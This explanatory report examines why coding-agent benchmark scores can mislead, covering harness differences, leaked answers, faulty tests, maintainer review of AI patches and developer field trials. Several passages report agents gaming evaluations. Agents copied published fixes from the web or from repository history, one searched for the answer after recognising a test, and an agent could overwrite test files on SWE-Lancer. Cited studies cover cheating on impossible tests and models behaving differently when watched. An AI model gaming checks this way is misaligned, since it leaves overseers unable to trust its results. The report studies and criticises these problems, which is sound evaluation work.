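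All these benchmarks give the agent one isolated task at a time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) instead used 58 chains of successive requests, in which the agent's earlier changes stay in the repository. There too, three more elaborate harnesses, including Codex, did no better than the minimal mini-SWE-agent with any of four models.

Harnesses with similar scores can differ a lot in token use and in how they fail. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses (OpenCode, Goose and OpenHands) on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by at most eight points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Differences in how the harnesses count tokens may explain part of this gap. Goose usually stopped when it got stuck, whereas OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution. Both count as failures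 on a benchmark, but a developer has to catch a wrong solution before it does damage.

### Memory, luck and the company serving the model

Anthropic's engineers noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match those on the official leaderboard, although the tasks were the same. Their system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory for the task, while the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes above that amount. They then ran one Claude model in one harness under six resource limits, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap at all. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with strict enforcement.

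Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't rise significantly, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 points because agents could now install large libraries and run test suites that needed a lot of memory. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system kills the container.

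The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the setups match. Gorinova and colleagues cite a similar result from AI21, an AI company that analysed more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs. The pass rate varied with the containers' resources, the way the system organised the runs, and the random seed, even with the model and harness fixed.

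Chance alone can produce a gap of several points. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, covering three models in two harnesses. Depending on the agent and its settings, the best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model choose the most likely next token every time. An improvement of two or three points measured in a single run may therefore be luck.

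A model with downloadable weights can also perform differently depending on which company runs it. Epoch AI tested several such models, mostly on science questions, and found that some providers cut off long answers or returned errors. In one case, an effort setting never reached the model, so low, medium and high effort performed the same. A coding agent depends on hundreds of replies from the model, so a developer who rents the same model from another provider may get worse results than the published score suggests.

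### Missing tools and leaked answers

A benchmark score can understate how well an agent would perform at work if the agent lacks tools it would have there. At a company, the agent might search an internal code index, read a design document, or send its change to a service that runs tests against a copy of the production database. For example, a payment bug might appear only when two internal services record different currencies for the same payment. An agent with access to both services could find the cause in minutes, while an agent with only the repository would have to guess.

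The available experiments mostly remove tools that the agent can replace, and they show little harm. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its shell in another, and both times Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks. Extra tools can even lower performance. Zhang and colleagues cite a case at the web company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. None of these experiments shows what an agent loses without an internal document or service that exists nowhere else.

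Access to the internet or a repository's history can instead inflate scores, because the published fixes for most SWE-bench-style tasks are still online. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports that Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks. In 57% of them, the agent found the merged fix or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost exactly. In 9%, it found the fix in later commits that remained in the benchmark's copy of the repository.

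Cursor then removed the history and blocked web access except for package downloads. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later commits from the benchmark's repositories, but an agent with web access can still look up a fix.

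An agent that copies a fix could sometimes have solved the task without it. According to the auditor, Claude Opus 4.8 used a retrieved fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by 14.1 points when Cursor blocked the sources of those fixes, so it still solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without copying. This estimate assumes that the restrictions affected only the tasks where it had copied. But they also blocked ordinary documentation, so the agent may have failed some tasks that it would otherwise have solved without copying.

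Leaks can also make extra effort look more useful than it is. On SWE-bench Multilingual, raising Claude Opus 4.8 from low to maximum effort added 11.7 points with open access but 7.7 points under Cursor's restrictions, about a third less. Cursor has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are flawed, but the largest drop it reported on SWE-bench Pro was for its own model.

Liu and Han found the same problem independently. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Claude's low rate contrasts sharply with Cursor's result, so whether a model fetches the fix seems to depend on the model version, the harness or the instructions as well as on access. Liu and Han discarded those results and enforced the offline rule at the network level instead of in the prompt. Terminal-Bench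 still relies on an instruction not to look for solutions, which may not be enough.

To match the tools of an intended deployment, an evaluator would install the same harness with the same permissions and connect the same search, documentation and test services. Any copies of internal documents and issue trackers would have to predate the fix so that they don't contain the answer. The agent should be able to download packages if developers' agents can. Open internet access is the hardest part to match, because a developer's agent needs it for documentation but a benchmark agent can use it to find the answer. Private code with no published fix avoids this conflict, which is one reason Jain prefers it. Popular harnesses release more than two versions a day, so the evaluator would also have to record the exact version. In Liu and Han's test, though, using a version of Claude Code from a year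 earlier changed Claude Opus 5's score by at most one task.

### Instructions and signs of a test

The evaluator also writes the system instructions, which the agent reads before the task. These can include a request to write tests, a mention of a time limit or an instruction never to give up. Ambig-SWE showed that such instructions strongly affect whether an agent asks questions, but their effect on pass rates may be smaller. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) cites an experiment in which prompts that added or removed testing changed outcomes by at most 2.6 points. That experiment used a minimal harness, and one that forces the agent to run tests before submitting could have a larger effect.

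An instruction can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Jain reports that agents looked for the published answer more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Limiting the number of turns can cause problems too. Vats and Golev stopped OpenHands after 40 turns, a limit it reached in eight or nine of 50 attempts with each model. An agent that knows the limit can save turns for checking its work and avoid being cut off halfway through an edit. A benchmark should therefore report the limit and whether the agent knew about it.

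Some agents notice they are in a test. Jain describes one that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program, using the copy installed in the container. That copy already included the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. An agent working for a developer would rarely see this clue, because the bug it has to fix usually still exists.

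*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, studied this kind of recognition in tests of whether a coding agent cheats. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 debugging tasks with a test that no honest solution could pass, and told it not to change the tests. A second model saw a record of each session beside a real coding session and had to say which was real. It mistook the artificial session for the real one 4.6% of the time when an AI had invented the setting, and 32.8% when the setting used real system instructions, tools and code. The figure would have been 50% if the model had been unable to tell the sessions apart.

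The more realistic settings didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in them, but the margin of error was large. A judge that compares two sessions afterwards may also recognize that one is a test when the agent didn't notice while working.

Agents may recognise a test without saying so. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add more type hints, which label the kind of data a function expects, when a task looked like a test. They then suppressed every statement of recognition they could detect in the models' reasoning. One model still showed a gap of 7 percentage points between test-like and ordinary tasks, and a smaller model showed a gap of 65 points. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment doesn't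 show how common the behaviour is in commercial models.

There is little evidence specific to coding. These studies concern cheating and coding style, and neither measures whether recognising a test changes an agent's pass rate on ordinary work. An agent that recognises a test might try harder, search for a published answer or behave as usual, and the size of any resulting error in benchmark scores is unknown.

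### What a score report must state

A reader can judge whether a score is likely to transfer to another setting only if the report states:

- the exact model version, effort setting and company that served the model
- the harness and its version, the tools it provided, any changes made for the benchmark, and the full system instructions
- the limits on time, steps, tokens, memory and processors, and what happened when an agent reached them
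- whether the agent could use the internet, download packages or read later commits, how the evaluator enforced any ban, and whether anyone checked for copied answers
- the number of attempts per task, how the evaluator chose the final one, and how much the score varied between runs
- the number of tasks left out, the treatment of infrastructure errors, and the cost per task.

CAIS comes close to this standard on computing limits and access. It states that each task had eight processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes, and explains how it hid the repository history and blocked GitHub. It also warns that stronger models may find ways around these measures.

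Omitted tasks can matter as much as a change of harness. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated the models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. An agent that solved 334 of 477 tasks would score 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 omitted tasks it solved.

The right setup also depends on the decision being made. Zhang and colleagues recommend either running every model in one specified harness or testing every model in several harnesses. A single shared harness suits a comparison between models, but a company choosing a tool needs a score for the model and harness it would use together. The company can run that test itself, though a small trial will reveal only large differences. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison of two harnesses on 45 tasks would detect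 a 13-point difference only about half the time, while a comparison on 445 tasks would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time.

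## Does passing the tests mean the work is good?

A benchmark score can be misleading even when the harness, tools and requests match a company's own, because the tests sometimes pass incorrect code or fail correct code. Even accurate tests check only how the code behaves, and a maintainer may reject working code for other reasons.

### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

For example, an agent might be asked to write `split_bill`, a function that divides a restaurant bill and charges any leftover cents to the first person. The hidden tests split 1000 cents and 900 cents among three people. The agent's code adds one cent to the first share whenever there is a remainder. It passes both tests, but splitting 1001 cents among three people leaves two cents over, and the code leaves one of those cents uncharged. Because the tests are too weak, the agent's score includes a task it didn't solve.

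Tests can also be too strict. Perhaps the maintainer put the new arithmetic in a separate function, `leftover_cents`, and the tests call it by name even though the issue never mentioned it. An agent that corrects the arithmetic inside `split_bill` has fixed the bug but fails the tests.

The last fault is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark tasks or their solutions. If the fix has been on GitHub for years, a model may reproduce it from memory without working out what was wrong. Contamination raises the score, but such a pass is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

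When tests reject some correct changes and accept some wrong ones, the errors can offset each other in the score. If an agent correctly solves 70 of 100 tasks, but the tests reject ten of its correct changes and accept six of its wrong ones, it scores 66%. That is close to its true rate of 70%, even though 16 of the verdicts are wrong. An equally skilled agent that has memorized the names the strict tests require would avoid the ten false rejections and score 76%.

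### Tests that reject correct code

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, so it had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every task that an engineer flagged.

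The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. The other seven had miscellaneous problems. All 82 had passed the 2024 screening, which was meant to remove such tasks.

One faulty task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that the diagrams it draws show declared types. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a solution without a function of that name fails before the tests can run on it. Another task describes one bug in `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy, but the tests cover three bugs because the original pull request fixed all three. Models often fixed the bug in the description but failed because of the other two.

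The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, but they probably contain fewer over-strict tests, since o3 solved them reliably.

If the 82 faulty tasks can't be solved without inside knowledge, an agent that lacks it can score at most 83.6%. But Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard page that is no longer updated with new models, put Claude Opus 5 first in September 2026 with 97.0%. That leaves only 15 failures, so Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic. OpenAI describes the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable, and a better model might guess more of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code. Claude Opus 5 might also have seen the answers.

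### Passes from memory

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter in Django, a framework for building websites, although the task description doesn't explicitly ask for it. The model wrote in its reasoning that a parameter of that name might have appeared around Django 4.1.

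To check other models for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the reference patch and the tests, and it had 15 turns to draw out details by varying its prompts. Where a model seemed to have memorized a lot, a separate judge model checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced exact details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash returned the new code and the exact line numbers of the change when given only a task's identifier.

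These results show that the models saw some of the tasks in training, but not how often they rely on that memory while working. A model that can recall a fix when questioned might also be able to find it independently. OpenAI reports that models did better on tasks they had seen, but doesn't estimate how many points memory adds to a score.

Other researchers have compared familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP, which found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most like their training data and on those least like it. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, describe a study where models such as OpenAI's o3-mini fixed most SWE-bench issues but did worse on issues from outside the benchmark. Neither comparison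 fully isolates the effect of memory, because the unfamiliar tasks may also be harder.

An agent can also copy the solution from the issue description, which requires no memory of the fix and little skill at repairing code. Martinez and Franch cite a manual check of 251 patches by an early agent, in which 32.67% of the issue descriptions contained the complete solution.

### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

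When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. Its questioning method had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro, and no model could reproduce an entire fix from memory. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

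An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated each one by running its tests and reading models' failed attempts, and a researcher then made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

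Most of the faults lower scores. Some tests check for details that the description leaves out, some descriptions omit requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and some point towards the wrong behaviour. Tests that are too thin to catch an incomplete fix raise scores instead. The engineers named thin tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of all public tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Subtracting these leaves 23% to 25% of tasks with faults that should make them harder to pass. One person who audited the whole benchmark judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, according to their reply to the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*.

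Yet the best model had reached 80.3% on the public tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Since it failed only 19.7% of them, it must have passed some tasks whose faults should have made them harder. It may have passed some of these by copying published fixes, as happened in Cursor's tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings for this reason. Because some faults lower scores and others raise them, it is hard to tell whether 80.3% overstates or understates the model's ability to solve such tasks.

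### Tests that accept wrong code

Weak tests are harder to notice than strict ones, because people investigate failures more often than passes. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for weak tests in SWE-bench by having GPT-4o write extra tests for its tasks, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. The researchers ran these on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had already passed. A correct patch should give the same results as the reference patch. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had missed something.

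In one task, a function in the plotting library seaborn has to fit a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values when some are missing. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from the *x* and *y* lists separately, and its code raised an error if the two lists ended up with different lengths. The code passed the project's own test, which has values missing from both lists, but a new test with a value missing only from *x* triggered the error.

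Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them were wrong. Yu and colleagues also found that the program that reads the test results sometimes mistook a line of commentary for the name of a test. After they fixed this, 79 wrong patches no longer passed. Allowing for overlap, the two corrections removed 169 passes from Verified and another 176 from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark.

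In late 2024, weak tests had little effect on the general level of scores, but they could change the order of agents that were close together. The 169 patches averaged fewer than four for each of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard, or less than one percentage point. But 11 of the 45 agents changed rank. Amazon's agent, which had been first with 55.0%, lost seven tasks, and the runner-up, devlo, lost three, leaving both at 53.6%.

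These figures are minimums. The method can find a weak test only if some agent has already passed the task, which was true of 81.6% of Verified's tasks at the time. GPT-4o will also have missed some cases. Martinez and Franch report higher estimates from studies that examined patches directly. One found that 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong. In the check of 251 patches from an early agent, 12.75% were wrong but passed. Martinez and Franch note that software engineering researchers have long tested for such patches, while papers written for an AI audience usually report only the pass rate.

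Benchmark builders can catch many of these faults before release. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Weak and over-strict tests both break outcome validity, while a solution left where the agent can find it breaks task validity.

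According to the checklist, builders of benchmarks graded by tests should have people verify the tests and should measure the tests' quality, for example by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Builders should also keep the answers out of the agent's reach and supply an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible. Then they should look for strange results in trial runs. If agents fail the easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

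Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shapes, and so overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. OSWorld, a benchmark of general computer use, instead understated one agent's score on its web-browser tasks by 28 points, because some tasks relied on live websites that had since changed.

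One of the easiest ways to check a benchmark is to run an agent that does nothing. Such an agent scored 38% on the airline part of τ-bench, because 38% of the tasks asked for something the rules forbid, and on those tasks the grader checked only that the database had not changed.

### An audit trail for leaderboards

A buyer who sees a score of 80% usually can't tell which of these checks anyone has done. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone publishing a score would say how they reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also publish a separate score for any tasks that are cleaner than the rest.

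Ganhotra argues that OpenAI's audits fall short of this standard because the company published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't recompute scores with the broken tasks excluded. Separate scores for sound and broken tasks can reveal much more than one overall score. For example, if 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, agents A and B could both score 80% overall even though A passes 95% of the sound tasks and 45% of the broken ones, while B passes 80% of each. A is clearly better at the tasks that measure skill, and B's high pass rate on the broken ones suggests that it memorized or copied solutions.

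AI companies already disclose some of the problem in footnotes. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted evidence of memorisation beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score, and Anthropic made a similar note about three benchmarks when it released Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a private benchmark called Expert-SWE, without saying what the tasks were or how anyone had vetted them.

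Publishing a list of each task's hidden requirements could cause a new leak, because the list might end up in training data. Publishing only a verdict on each task would avoid most of that risk and still let others recompute the scores.

### Would a maintainer merge the code?

The main evidence on how often maintainers would reject code that passes the tests is *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

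METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 pull requests from AI agents, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the 31 that had failed served as a check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before.

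METR put each patch into a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub as they normally would. They knew that some patches came from people but not which ones. METR placed different attempts at the same issue in separate rounds and found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw an issue again. Maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

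### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged every one. Reviewers disagree about style, and a project's standards can change over the years. Judging agents by the raw acceptance rate would blame them for these disagreements, so METR divides each model's rate by the human one:

adjusted score = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

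If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 / 0.68, or 50%. The adjusted score equals the test score when maintainers accept the model's passing patches as often as the human ones. For example, if such a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks, maintainers would accept its patches on 0.68 × 60, or 40.8%, and dividing by 0.68 gives 60% again. An adjusted score below the test score therefore means that maintainers accepted the model's passing patches less often than the human ones.

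After adjustment, the share of tasks on which maintainers would have merged the models' patches was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the share on which the patches passed the tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average, while maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR says that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after the adjustment, though these averages imply about 42%.

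The human rate is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. By an ordinary margin-of-error calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins for the gap don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be substantial at either end of that range, shrinking to about 16 points if the human rate were 54% and widening to about 29 points if it were 80%.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject, which would be unfair to the agents if the tests often failed good code. Among the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, the maintainers found only one issue where the tests had failed a valid patch. This looks better for the benchmark than OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of its tasks are faulty. But with only 27 issues, the true share of issues where the tests fail valid patches could be as high as 19%. Also,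 if a maintainer rejects a patch for its style, that doesn't show that the tests were right to fail it.

### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers refused patches for three main reasons. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and some worked but were poorly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The first two reasons mean that the benchmark's tests had accepted faulty code.

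The earlier estimates of wrong patches suggest how much of the gap comes from weak tests. If 7.8% to 12.75% of passing patches were wrong and the rest were as acceptable as human ones, the adjusted score would fall 4 to 7 points below the test score. Other causes, including poor quality, would then account for more than two-thirds of the 24.2-point gap. The calculation is rough, because maintainers who know a project well may spot bugs that other reviewers miss.

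The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than its predecessor's, but on many tasks that the earlier model had failed outright, the only problem with its patches was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

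Maintainers can reject a patch that is nearly acceptable, so METR also asked them how close each patch came to being mergeable. Counting every patch rated more than 80% of the way there as accepted raised the human acceptance rate from 68% to about 85%. The models' adjusted scores by this measure were still only about half their test scores, so disagreement over small details can't explain the whole gap.

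### Is the gap growing?

Scores from the maintainers also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests. METR calls this difference only suggestive. Its standard error is 5.5, so it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Without GPT-5, the only one of the five models that was not the best available at its release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

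The results for separate projects also support a firm finding about the level but only a weak one about the trend. In the last column, a positive number means that maintainers' scores rose more slowly than test scores.

| Project | Gap between test and maintainer scores (points) | Difference in yearly progress (points, with standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
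| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |
| All three | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |

Every project has a large gap, but the trend is reversed for scikit-learn. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences between projects may only reflect differences between maintainers.

Forecasters often convert scores into a time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person an hour. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on SWE-bench Verified was about 50 minutes based on the tests, but about 8 minutes based on maintainers' reviews. The exact figures are unreliable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the time horizon, but could not tell whether the time horizon grows more slowly when maintainers judge the work.

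### How far the result applies

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent submitted one patch and never saw a review, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The study therefore compared agents' first submissions with human patches that were ready to merge. METR thinks better instructions, such as telling an agent to follow the project's conventions, could fix many of the quality problems.

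The reviews also differed from normal ones. Projects usually run continuous integration, which automatically tests each pull request and checks its formatting, but this didn't work with the old versions of the code. In real work, an agent could have used the error messages to correct its patch. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in their projects, and this could have made the gap look larger. METR made other choices that favoured the agents. It removed leftover debugging files, told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, and asked them to overlook missing tests, though they would normally require tests.

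The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and METR used runs recorded by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes a significant upgrade to that harness in February 2026. A better harness might have produced more passing patches, but METR guesses that it would raise test scores and maintainers' scores about equally.

### Harder tasks in an earlier study

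METR's *Research Update* had examined the same question in August 2025 with much larger changes. The human patches averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The 18 tasks came from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis, and had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points.

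METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and judged none of them ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one had a fault in its main function. Zero out of four is weak evidence by itself, because an agent that wrote a mergeable patch a third of the time would still have about a 20% chance of failing all four times.

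The two studies can't be combined into one acceptance rate. The August reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, and they required tests and documentation, while the later study excused missing tests. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than much everyday software. A team building a small internal tool might have accepted some of the patches that the reviewers rejected.

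A patch that isn't ready to merge can still save work. METR estimated that the four passing patches would need 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the time a typical task had taken a person. The estimate is rough and subjective, and it comes from people comparing the agent's patch with the finished human one. Still, it shows why neither the test score nor the merge rate measures an agent's usefulness by itself, since a passing patch that is two-thirds finished counts fully toward the first and not at all toward the second.

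### What about the models of 2026?

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind comparison with newer models. Code quality improved between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have narrowed. But 2026 models may also be better at passing tests without producing code that maintainers want.

The closest evidence comes from companies whose benchmarks grade more than correct behaviour. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7% on its Senior SWE-Bench. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode, which scores changes by maintainers' criteria, has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. Low scores on these benchmarks suggest that strong models still often fall short of a stricter standard. But the scores can't show whether the 24.2-point gap has changed, because the tasks are different and harder,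 and no maintainers compared the agents' patches with human ones without knowing which was which.

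## What do studies of working developers show?

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed patches for old benchmark tasks. Field studies follow developers doing work they chose themselves. Together, these studies measure at least four outcomes: whether a project accepts a change, how much time the developer saves, how much finished software a firm produces, and how well the code holds up over the following months.

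A single task can go well by one of these measures and badly by another. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add public holidays to a booking system. Explaining the task and checking the result takes 50 minutes, and writing the code by hand would have taken 40. A colleague merges the change, so it counts as accepted even though using the agent took ten minutes longer. If the colleague took a week to review it, the firm may ship the feature no sooner than it would have without the agent. And if the code mishandles holidays that move, such as Easter, someone will have to fix it next spring. A benchmark score might predict that the change would be merged, but not the developer's time, the release date or the later repair.

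### Time saved: METR's two trials

METR directly measured how long tasks took in a randomised trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

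In one issue, a function that splits text into sentences returned an extra sentence for every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!". The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

The trial's result is a percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

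Allowing AI increased completion time by 19% across 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%.

Earlier studies counted lines of code or pull requests and found that AI raised output. Becker and colleagues avoided such counts because AI can raise them without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. Fixing the list of tasks before the coin flip removes much of this problem.

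The slowdown was measured among developers who knew their code extremely well, worked on projects with strict standards, and used tools that are now outdated. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, found evidence that five contributed, and warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere. METR later suggested that benchmarks may have exaggerated how useful the models were, because AI systems are probably better at work that a program can grade, and developers often need work that a program can't grade. The trial can't test that idea, because it compared AI with no AI and so doesn't show whether a model with a higher benchmark score would have slowed the developers down less.

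METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

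A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI. For the returning developers, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 82 minutes with it, but the data are compatible with times from 62 to 109 minutes. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR trusts these estimates less than the intervals suggest, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would bar them from using it on half their tasks. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

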